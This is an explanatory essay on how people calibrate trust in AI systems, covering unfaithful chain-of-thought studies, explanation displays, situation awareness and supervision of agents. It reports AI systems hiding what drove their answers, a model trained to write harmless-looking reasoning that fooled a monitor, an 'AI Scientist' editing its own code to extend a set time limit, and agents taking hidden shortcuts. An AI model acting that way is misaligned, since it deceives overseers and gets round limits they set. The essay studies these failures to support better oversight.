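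Which outcome is worse depends on the cost of an error, because the second model has also given users 100 extra right answers. With the payoffs from the assembly-line game, the first model would earn $4 and the second would lose $8. If a wrong answer cost only as much as a right one earned, both models would earn the same amount.

The researchers then compared how well eight models' performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best (0.569 out of a maximum of 1) when they gave equal weight to both kinds of mistaken expectation, but worst (0.379) when they weighted false confidence 99 times as heavily as false doubt. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best under that second weighting, at 0.392. They conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

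The evidence for this reversal is thin. The scores under the heavier weighting differ by little more than 0.01, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe, rather than from people choosing what to ask. The scores are better evidence that people would be overconfident in both models when they fail. They imply that people would give GPT-4 an average chance of about 62% of being right on questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%.

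All of these models are now old, and current ones would not make many of the same mistakes, but expectations can still go wrong in the same way. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers against assuming that a model that does well on one task will do well on related tasks, as a person would. It cites a 2025 paper by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", where a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that any human who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly but misjudge which sentences contain one. This is evidence about models rather than users' expectations, but most users presumably know less about language models than the researchers being warned, so they may make the same assumption.

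Users of language models also get poor feedback. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 68% said they had noticed it state something false, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. People can learn only from the errors they notice, and fluent answers make errors easy to miss. Ryser and colleagues also cite an industry survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI output.

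Errors become harder to learn from as they become rarer. If a model is wrong on 2% of questions of some kind, a user needs to see about 35 answers to have an even chance of encountering at least one error. If she checks only a third of the answers, she needs about 100, and one error still won't show her a pattern.

Ryser and colleagues asked respondents how false answers had affected their trust, and 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large fall. These figures are self-reported, and some of those who reported a large fall had first heard about false answers from the survey. Some respondents whose trust didn't change had been sceptical from the start, so no change isn't necessarily a bad sign.

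About 11% said that they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example by trusting ChatGPT less when a decision was important. It is sensible to check answers more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, but a user can do this without knowing the error boundary, that is, which answers are likely to be wrong.

Developers also replace language models every few months, often before a user has seen enough errors to learn from. As with the officer's updated route system, her habits may suit a model she no longer uses. But some of what she knows might carry over. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to predict whether other models would answer questions correctly. Its predictions transferred better to unfamiliar models than to an unfamiliar set of questions, which suggests that different models tend to get the same questions wrong. The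 researchers also found that a model had no noticeable advantage in predicting its own successes, so a record of past results was about as useful as any information the model had about itself.

The predictor learned from a large record of right and wrong answers, unlike a person who has noticed a handful of errors. If the result holds for people, a lawyer who has learned that language models fabricate citations should keep checking citations when a new model comes out. She should be less confident that a model that now gets its citations right will summarise a contract correctly.

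## When a language model's displayed reasoning misleads

A user who has not learned where a language model goes wrong can still try to judge each answer by the reasoning shown with it. Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the trace, whereas DeepSeek R1, an openly available model, shows the whole text. A user can check either version for mistakes as a teacher marks a pupil's working, which usually shows how the pupil got the answer. The trace, however, may not show how the model got its answer.

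### Following every step to a wrong answer

Suppose a student asks a model for five times the cosine of 50 degrees and mentions that she got 4. The right answer is about 3.2. The model replies that the cosine of 50 degrees is 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4, so she is correct. She knows what a cosine is, follows both steps, and accepts the answer.

The student is invented, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like hers, taken from Lindsey and colleagues. A model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out a derivation ending in 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to produce an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4.

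The student's mistake involves a gap in faithfulness, because the text presents 0.8 as the cosine of 50 degrees when the number came from her own answer. If she had known that, she would have seen that the model's agreement was no evidence that she was right. There is no gap in comprehension, since she understands what the model wrote, although someone who didn't know what a cosine is would not. There is also a gap in detection, because to notice the error she needs to know that the cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64, and she can't learn that from the sentence.

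These gaps are largely independent. The student could find the error in seconds with a calculator, even if she never learned where the 0.8 came from. A faithful trace, however, might not have helped her. If the model had actually computed the cosine and got it wrong, it might have written the same two lines, and she would have accepted them just as readily.

Unfaithful reasoning can also make a user reject a right answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the longest side is 16, but later uses the correct length, 13, in the sum without mentioning the change. A user who spots the 16 has found a mistake in the reasoning and may reject the answer, even though it is right.

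### How often the reasoning leaves out the cause

Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It does not have to report every internal computation. Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, asking it again with a hint that points to one option, and selecting the cases where the model switches to that option. Since the hint apparently caused the switch, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

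In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether a model's displayed reasoning acknowledges hints that change its answer. They added six types of hint to questions from two academic benchmarks. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

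Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 openly available models from nine developers. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to a wrong option. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table covers the five hints that Young added as text. (The sixth only reordered the options, and it changed few answers.)

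| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
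| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

In about 3,100 cases, a model switched to a wrong answer that Young had planted and gave reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint. The models were least likely to acknowledge the two hints that most resemble ordinary conversation, which were a reminder of something the model had said earlier and a mention of what an expert thinks. Few users tell a model that they have stolen an answer key, but many give it hints like these two, much as the student does when she says she got 4.

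The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size. In the two families where Young tested an older and a newer model, the newer one acknowledged hints more often (89.9% versus 74.8% for DeepSeek, and 68.3% versus 56.3% for Qwen). These results suggest that low rates are not inevitable, though two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

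We should be cautious about any single rate, because the results depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study, 59% in a study by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the gap between his figure and Anthropic's to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When he replaced the judge with both keyword rules and a panel of three models, his overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The kind of hint matters even more. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

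The test can also make a trace look less faithful or more faithful than it is. A model that was unsure of its answer might have switched to the hinted option for some other reason, and Young would still have counted the hint as the cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper, argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look again at an option and find good reasons for it, and those reasons might then determine the answer. Barez and colleagues say that a model that always mentioned hints could still leave out other causes.

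*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, with no hints or other additions. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

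### Why a trace can differ from the computation

One likely cause is that language models carry out many computations in parallel, while a trace has to present them one at a time. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined an ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying digits from one column to the next. That method works, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

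A model may also have several ways to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144. If researchers delete that line, the model still answers 12, so the line had little effect. This suggests that reasoning traces should be more faithful on hard problems, where the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. Barez and colleagues think this may be so, but they list it as a question for research.

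Training can make a model's displayed reasoning more misleading. In work by Baker and colleagues, developers rewarded a model partly for how its reasoning looked to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out a harmful strategy.

Researchers themselves often take traces at face value. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 217 of the papers depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. They recommend keeping traces for communication and monitoring, but object to treating a trace as an explanation without testing it.

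Users may also see much less than the researchers did. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final responses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in none of the responses. Keyword searches count mentions even when the model did not rely on the hint, so the 87.5% probably overstates faithfulness. Even so, someone who read the trace would often have found a warning that was missing from the response. This is a good argument for showing users the full trace, if they can use it.

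### When people cannot solve the problem themselves

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces help people judge an answer they can't work out themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to read an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems.

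Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five displays. Each participant saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a basic payment. One display showed only the answer, another added R1's full trace, and a third added a summary of the trace. The other two added an explanation written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3. In one, the explanation supported the answer, and in the other it gave arguments for and against it.

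| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The table shows that people who saw a full trace accepted wrong answers almost as often as people who saw only the answer, but accepted right answers considerably more often. The trace therefore reduced underreliance and left overreliance almost unchanged. The fuller display in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task had the same effect. The full trace also did as well as the two-sided explanation, measured by the difference between the two acceptance rates. For traces, these results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided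 explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, doesn't support the conclusion either. This measure differs from the overreliance rate. False trust was 47.3% with the answer alone, higher than with any of the explanations (40.9% to 43.9%).

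The study was also small, with 25 people per group, each of whom made several judgements. The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance, and the main text gives no significance tests. The trace's effect on right answers, about 15 in a hundred, is less likely to be chance, though still uncertain with so few people.

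The most useful evidence of persuasion comes from asking participants, after each problem, whether the explanation they saw had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the full trace helpful in only 56.5% of responses, compared with 83% for the argument in favour of the answer. Yet the argument could not have shown how R1 reached its answer, because another model, V3, wrote it afterwards on instructions to explain why the answer was correct.

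This feeling strongly influenced what they accepted. When participants found a trace helpful they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and when they did not they accepted it 36% of the time. From the published percentages we can work out how often the answers were right:

| Participant's view of the trace | Answers that were right | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
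|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55% | 87% | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 44% | 36% | 53% | 22% |

Answers were only slightly more likely to be right when participants found the trace helpful, but participants treated its helpfulness as strong evidence. They accepted almost every answer whose trace they found helpful, whether it was right or wrong. When they found a two-sided explanation helpful, they accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. This supports two-sided explanations more strongly than the overall results do, although participants chose which explanations to call helpful, so the groups of answers aren't strictly comparable.

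It is less clear whether participants understood the traces. Asking people whether an explanation helped shows only whether they felt they understood it. Palod and colleagues could have asked participants which step an answer depended on, or what R1 would do with a slightly different problem. Such questions would show whether people accepted wrong answers because they misread the reasoning or because, like the student, they understood it but couldn't find the fault.

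### When people can do some of the reasoning

The second study used problems that participants could at least attempt. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logical reasoning problems like those in the law school entrance test. Participants had to consult an AI chat at least once on each problem before answering. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time, and did not tell participants this.

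One group of 187 people saw only the AI's answer. Another 189 saw a summary of its reasoning together with the answer. The remaining 183 saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer, which Fernandes and colleagues hoped would encourage people to form their own view before seeing the AI's. They predicted the summary and the full trace would each improve people's scores.

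| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Extra confidence on right answers (points out of 100) | 6.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 |

Participants who saw the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, but thought they had done just as well. The comparison isn't entirely fair. GPT-5 produced the other groups' answers and summaries but doesn't expose its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. Both models scored five out of ten on the problems, but their writing styles or mistakes may have differed.

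The comparison between summaries and bare answers avoids this problem because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries increased trust but not performance. The AI was right half the time in either case, so greater reliability did not justify the extra trust. This is better evidence about overtrust than most of the experiments described so far, which measured only what people accepted. But the increase in trust was small, about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

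The last row of the table shows how well participants could tell which of their own answers were right. Their confidence was only about five or six points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and displaying the AI's reasoning made no significant difference to this gap.

The study is less informative about overreliance because its results do not separate the problems the AI got right from those it got wrong. As in the storm example, people with the same score may differ widely in how much bad advice they accept. The full trace might have made people follow the AI more, or confused them into rejecting good answers.

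Participants' descriptions of what they did support the first possibility. With the full trace, 35% said they used the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's. One in ten of those with the full trace found it a burden, and one participant asked the AI to "dumb it down". The button doesn't seem to have done much to make people think first. Participants could press it without committing to an answer of their own, unlike in designs where people judge before seeing the AI's answer.

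Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed reading fluent reasoning and took their enjoyment as a sign that they were doing well. People who saw reasoning rated the chat as more interesting and exciting, and those ratings predicted how far they overestimated their scores. But participants gave the ratings at the end, so believing they had done well may have led them to rate the chat more favorably.

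The two studies seem to conflict on full traces, which helped people recognise right answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment but lowered scores in Fernandes and colleagues'. This may be because Fernandes and colleagues' participants had useful reasoning of their own, which the trace displaced. Some of Palod and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 64% with a trace. When they said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 47% and 59%. The groups who said they knew the answers were small, so the explanation still needs to be tested in a better experiment.

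### The user's confidence and the model's

A model has some information about how likely its answer is to be right, but the user may get a different impression from reading it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues measured this difference by comparing users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and its explanation leaves the user 85% sure, the gap is 25 percentage points. Palod and colleagues report that users in this study overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

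Fernandes and colleagues mention expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but…", among the changes that can reduce overreliance. These phrases help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. But Xiong and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words, particularly on tasks that require specialised knowledge.

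Even accurate confidence has limits. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. People could not tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants had the same problem with "highly confident" recommendations. Users still have to check answers themselves, though worded uncertainty can help them choose which ones to check.

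### Making answers cheaper to check

Researchers had found that explanations could be persuasive well before language models wrote reasoning traces. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), argue that explanations help when they make the answer easier to check.

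Suppose one in five of the citations a language model gives a lawyer is fabricated, and each fabricated citation she files takes her an hour to put right. The consequences in a real court might be worse. Accepting a citation unchecked then loses her 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average. If finding and confirming a case takes 20 minutes, she saves time by accepting every citation unchecked. If the model supplies a link that lets her confirm a case in one minute, she saves time by checking them all. A fluent paragraph about why the case supports her argument doesn't change either calculation, because she still has to find out whether the case exists.

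The same account fits the convoy task, where naming a hazard gave participants something to check. It also shows that a trace can sometimes help with checking. The student could use her calculator to test the claim that the cosine of 50 degrees is 0.8, and she knows to test it only because the model wrote it down. The trace would be less useful if it ran to several thousand words and she didn't know which line to test.

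Fernandes and colleagues treat their results as evidence against the view that people check when checking takes little effort. They read Vasconcelos and colleagues as predicting that explanations which take effort to engage with will reduce overreliance, and full traces take effort but didn't help. But if that view is right, we would expect poor results with long traces. Participants with full traces also didn't report a significantly higher workload than the others, which suggests that many of them skimmed the text rather than checking it.

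In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) used general knowledge questions to compare several things a language model might add to its answers. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found earlier. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies in the model's text.

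Sources fit well with the view that overtrust depends on how much effort checking takes, because a user can look at one without solving the problem. Inconsistencies take even less effort to check. A user who reads that the cosine is 0.8 in one line and 0.64 in another can see that something is wrong without knowing trigonometry. But as the triangle example shows, an inconsistent trace can end in a right answer, so a user who rejects every answer whose trace contains a contradiction will reject some correct ones.

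Comparing answers side by side may help for a similar reason. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that people tended to trust a model's response whatever kind of explanation came with it, but that false explanations lowered their trust when they ranked several responses. An explanation that seems fine by itself may look worse beside one that contradicts it. But comparing responses also made people prefer those with an explanation, especially one written after the answer, so explanations could still sway them.

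The most helpful displays therefore look recognisably different to the user when the answer is wrong. A dead link or a contradiction can reveal the error, as can a named fact that the user can look up. One-sided explanations mostly persuade, because a model can write them as fluently for wrong answers as for right ones. Summaries of reasoning have the same weakness, and in Fernandes and colleagues' study they raised trust without improving performance. The evidence on full traces is mixed. They can help people accept right answers, but neither user study shows that they help people reject wrong ones.

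Two-sided explanations are promising but unproven. In one example from Palod and colleagues, R1 solved an integral correctly, but the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make with such a problem, such as forgetting to halve a quantity. R1 had made none of them. An objection like this could be raised against almost any answer. To help users tell wrong answers from right ones, the opposing argument has to point to something in the particular solution that they can check.

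Even a display that reduces overreliance may not improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues (2025) that tested several ways to change how people rely on language models' advice. These reduced overreliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate overall. Showing sources might have the same weakness if people reject correct answers that lack a link. Sources also let people check only part of an answer. A lawyer who follows a link and finds a real case knows that the model did not invent the case, but she still has to read it to learn whether it supports her argument.

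## Keeping awareness through long tasks and many agents

Someone supervising a system that works for hours can't give it the full attention she could give a single answer, and her knowledge of the situation becomes a little more outdated with each action the system takes. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had many hours to notice that their ship was off course, but they didn't. Human factors researchers call operators who have lost track in this way "out of the loop", and have found that they struggle to take over when the automation fails.

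### Why awareness fades when the system does the work

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people who navigated with the help of an expert system, an early kind of AI that gives specialist advice. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of control they had kept while the system was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

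Endsley and Kiris consider several causes: vigilance falls when little happens, people become complacent about a system that keeps being right, and automation can change the feedback that operators receive. But they think the most likely cause in their experiment was the shift from active to passive processing. An officer who plots a course has to relate the depth of the water to the tide and the traffic. If she watches a system plot it, she can read the same numbers without relating them. If this is right, making people look at the screen will not be enough, which fits the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while watching the road.

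Complacency, by contrast, makes people monitor less. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, slides for a National Academies event, Wickens says that people who supervise highly automated systems look less at the automated process, so they miss the moment when the automation fails. Those who do notice may not understand what it was doing, and then intervene wrongly or too late. Wickens compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, because the more of a task a system does, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails.

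Endsley's "automation conundrum", restated in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, is that operators become less able to take over as automation becomes more reliable and does more of the work. One reason is lack of practice, because someone who uses a very reliable system may never have seen it fail. Wickens therefore recommends letting people experience a failure in training, before they meet one at work.

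Paying less attention to a reliable system is partly sensible, since attention has other uses, but people are poor at knowing when they have let it slip too far. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. These answers need not contradict each other. Endsley suggests that a driver freed from steering may sometimes see more of the road and at other times let her attention wander, so her awareness varies more. But if she mainly remembers the times she saw more, she may not realise when her attention has lapsed.

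### How far live displays make up for the loss

According to the summary of the National Academies report, real-time transparency significantly compensates for the poor performance of people who are out of the loop. If so, an operator could leave the work to the system and still know enough to step in. The evidence in the report's chapter on transparency is mainly a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues, along with experiments by Mercado and colleagues and by Selkowitz and colleagues.

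The review supports the claim most directly, because it concerns what happens when automation fails. In Wickens's summary, 12 of the 15 studies found that transparency reduced the harm from a failure, and sometimes eliminated it, while none found that it increased the harm. These results are consistent, but a count of studies doesn't show how large the benefits were, or how long people had been watching before the failure. Wickens also defines transparency broadly enough to include training before use and easy access to the raw data, so live displays of a system's reasoning may not account for all of the benefit.

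In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, adding the agent's reasons to a basic display substantially reduced overreliance, raising the rate at which people rejected wrong advice by 12 percentage points. Adding the agent's uncertainty raised it by another 14. Acceptance of right advice rose by 11 points with the reasons and another 2 with the uncertainty. But the participants were constantly judging proposed plans for uninhabited vehicles, so the experiment could not show whether a display helps someone who has only watched for an hour.

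Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed tests of the three-level transparency model that Chen's group developed in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US nuclear industry. According to their review, Mercado and colleagues did not report any effect on situation awareness. Selkowitz and colleagues found some of the predicted gains in awareness, but the effects were small and other predictions failed. A later experiment by Guznov and colleagues found no effect on awareness. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that it would be premature to call the model validated, partly because designers have put different information at the same level in different displays.

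A statistical review was also discouraging. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 suitable experiments on transparency, of which only 12 measured situation awareness. In one analysis that combined ten studies of task performance, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency helps on average. This is weak evidence of no benefit, because displays that help and displays that distract can cancel out in an average. The doubts are also less independent than they look, since Jamieson was one of Rajabiyazdi's mentors. (Much of the favourable evidence comes from a few laboratories too.)

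Transparency has had mixed results in realistic simulators. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation on systems that steer ships away from collisions, found that transparency affected operators' awareness and performance but not their mental workload. In a nuclear power plant simulator, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components. They could not replicate the benefit when the automation carried out a whole procedure. Long-running agents also carry out whole procedures, so this result is a reason for caution about expecting transparency to help people supervise them.

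A clear display can also lead people to check less. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft et al., 2023) found that greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but people verified the automation's work less often. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, because people saved time without making worse decisions. Over a long task, though, an operator who checks less may be slower to find an error that the display doesn't reveal.

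Some people may be unable to use the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency made people's use of automation more accurate only if they were good at controlling their attention. The study compared different people and did not track how the same person changed with fatigue. But if attention is what matters, the display may help least when operators are tired and need it most, such as in the third hour of a shift.

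The evidence therefore supports the National Academies' claim better for people making decisions with a system than for people watching it run. A useful experiment would have operators supervise an almost faultless system for an hour or more, some with its reasons displayed and some without, and measure what they knew just before the first failure and how well they handled the failure.

### Taking part in an agent's plan

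Language models now do this kind of extended work as agents, which use tools to take actions. If passive watching is the problem, giving users a part in the work should help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, including booking flights and paying by credit card.

The agent, working in a simulated environment, first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out through a sequence of tool calls. Users could take part at either stage, by changing the plan or by correcting individual actions. He et al. examined how involvement at each stage affected users' trust and the task's outcome.

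Taking part helped users fix imperfect plans and errors in execution, which improved the agent's performance. However, it did not calibrate their trust in the outcomes. He et al. suggest that users trusted the agent because its plan looked plausible, even when it was wrong. Taking part also imposed a high cognitive load, made users less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

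A plan can seem plausible because each step is sensible, yet lack a necessary check. Suppose a user needs to fly to a meeting that starts at nine. The agent proposes to search for flights that morning, choose the cheapest, enter her details and pay. She approves the plan and watches the agent carry out each step correctly. Because no step compares the arrival time with the start of the meeting, she could miss the meeting even though she and the agent share an understanding of the plan.

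Omissions in a plan are hard to spot because nothing on the screen marks what is missing, and reading a plan is more passive than making one. If the user had first written down what the trip required, her list would have included "arrive by eight", and she could have checked the agent's plan for it. Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's has had mixed results with single answers, but it might work better with plans, where the user can compare two lists.

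The higher load is consistent with the Mars task, where people also worked harder when they had more to consider. A user might accept the extra work to make a large payment but not to set an alarm clock. He and colleagues recommend fitting users' involvement to the task and the person.

### Tracing an agent's work in a laboratory

When an agent runs a scientific analysis, its users may have to understand hundreds of actions instead of a short plan. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory. The team tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis, drawing a graph or updating a file of results.

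Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut, used misaligned data or relied on a flawed reference. The output can look right because the fault lies in how the agent produced it. Passi and Singh attribute these failures to gaps between the user's goal, the agent's plan and what the agent does. The agent can misread the goal when it writes the plan, and it can depart from the plan when it runs into an error or lacks information.

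Developers at Sakana AI limited how long their "AI Scientist" could spend on an experiment. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who looked only at the finished experiment would not have known that the system had tried to remove a limit she had set.

Passi and Singh describe three ways to supervise an agent. Users can audit its work afterwards, monitor it live, or steer it by setting its task, permissions and constraints before it starts. To intervene effectively in any of these ways, users need to be able to control the agent, for example with a pause button. They also need to know its limits and see what it is doing, so that they can tell when to use that control.

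The fieldwork is stronger evidence about auditing than about live monitoring, because the laboratory team ran the tasks under conditions fixed in advance and then examined the outputs and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously. The team were also experts whose job was to find failures, so an office worker with a deadline would presumably find fewer. But because the team sought out failures, these cases cannot show how often ordinary users miss a serious error.

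Passi and Singh recommend selective transparency, which means giving users cues that suit the field, the task and their own knowledge. They argue that an agent loses much of its value if its user must review every action, but that a user who sees too little only appears to supervise it. Earlier experiments give this some support. In the convoy task, showing the age of a report alongside the reason removed most of the benefit of showing the reason. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, Bhaskara also found that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best outcome.

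The proposal's weakness is that someone has to decide beforehand what will matter. A display for the AI Scientist might reasonably have shown each experiment's results and running time but left out routine edits to the code. Researchers could test selective displays by planting some faults that the chosen cues cover and some that they don't. They could then compare users who see those cues with users who see the full log. If the cues make people more likely to miss the uncovered faults, designers would have to weigh that against the faults the cues help people find.

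### How many actions a person can follow

Whatever the display shows, the user needs time to understand it. Suppose an agent takes 240 actions an hour, or one every 15 seconds, and a user needs 30 seconds to understand each. (These figures are assumptions, and real ones will vary a great deal.) The share of actions she can follow is

share = T / (n × a × s)

where T is the number of seconds per hour she can spend on supervision, n is the number of agents, a is the number of actions each agent takes per hour, and s is the number of seconds she needs per action.

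| | Supervising full time | Supervising 15 minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 agents | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 20 agents | 2.5% | 0.6% |

A display that let a supervisor understand each action in 15 seconds would double every figure in the table, but doubling the number of agents would cancel the gain. If an employer makes someone responsible for four agents and gives her 15 minutes of each hour to supervise them, she has to answer for 97% of their actions without seeing them. Passi and Singh warn that people in this position end up taking the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

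A user who tries to follow every action also falls steadily behind. If the agent makes a mistake on its 40th action, ten minutes into the task, she will reach it 20 minutes into the task. By then the agent has taken another 40 actions, some of which may depend on the mistake. She can stop the agent then, but she will have to work out how much to undo.

Using more agents also creates new places for errors. As Passi and Singh note, one agent may pass incomplete information to another or fail to request information it needs. Each agent's actions may then look correct, so a user who follows only one agent will see nothing wrong.

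### Every step, a sample or decision points

If a user can't follow everything, she has to choose what to check. Suppose one agent completes a task in 240 actions, ten of which are decision points, such as deleting a file or excluding some measurements from an analysis. She could check every action, a random 30, or only the ten decision points, with 90 seconds for each. The figures in the table are based on her recognising every error she looks at, so they are upper limits.

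| What she checks | Her time | Chance of finding an error in one decision | Chance of finding an error in one routine action | Chance of finding an error repeated in 20 routine actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 120 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 actions at random | 15 minutes | 12.5% | 12.5% | 94% |
| 10 decision points | 15 minutes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Checking everything takes two hours for an hour of the agent's work. That could still be worthwhile if the task would have taken her all day. But the 100% in the first row is the least believable figure in the table, because vigilance tends to fall when someone spends two hours reading mostly correct actions. Telling her to be careful may not help much. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display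 carefully, but it did not make their decisions more accurate.

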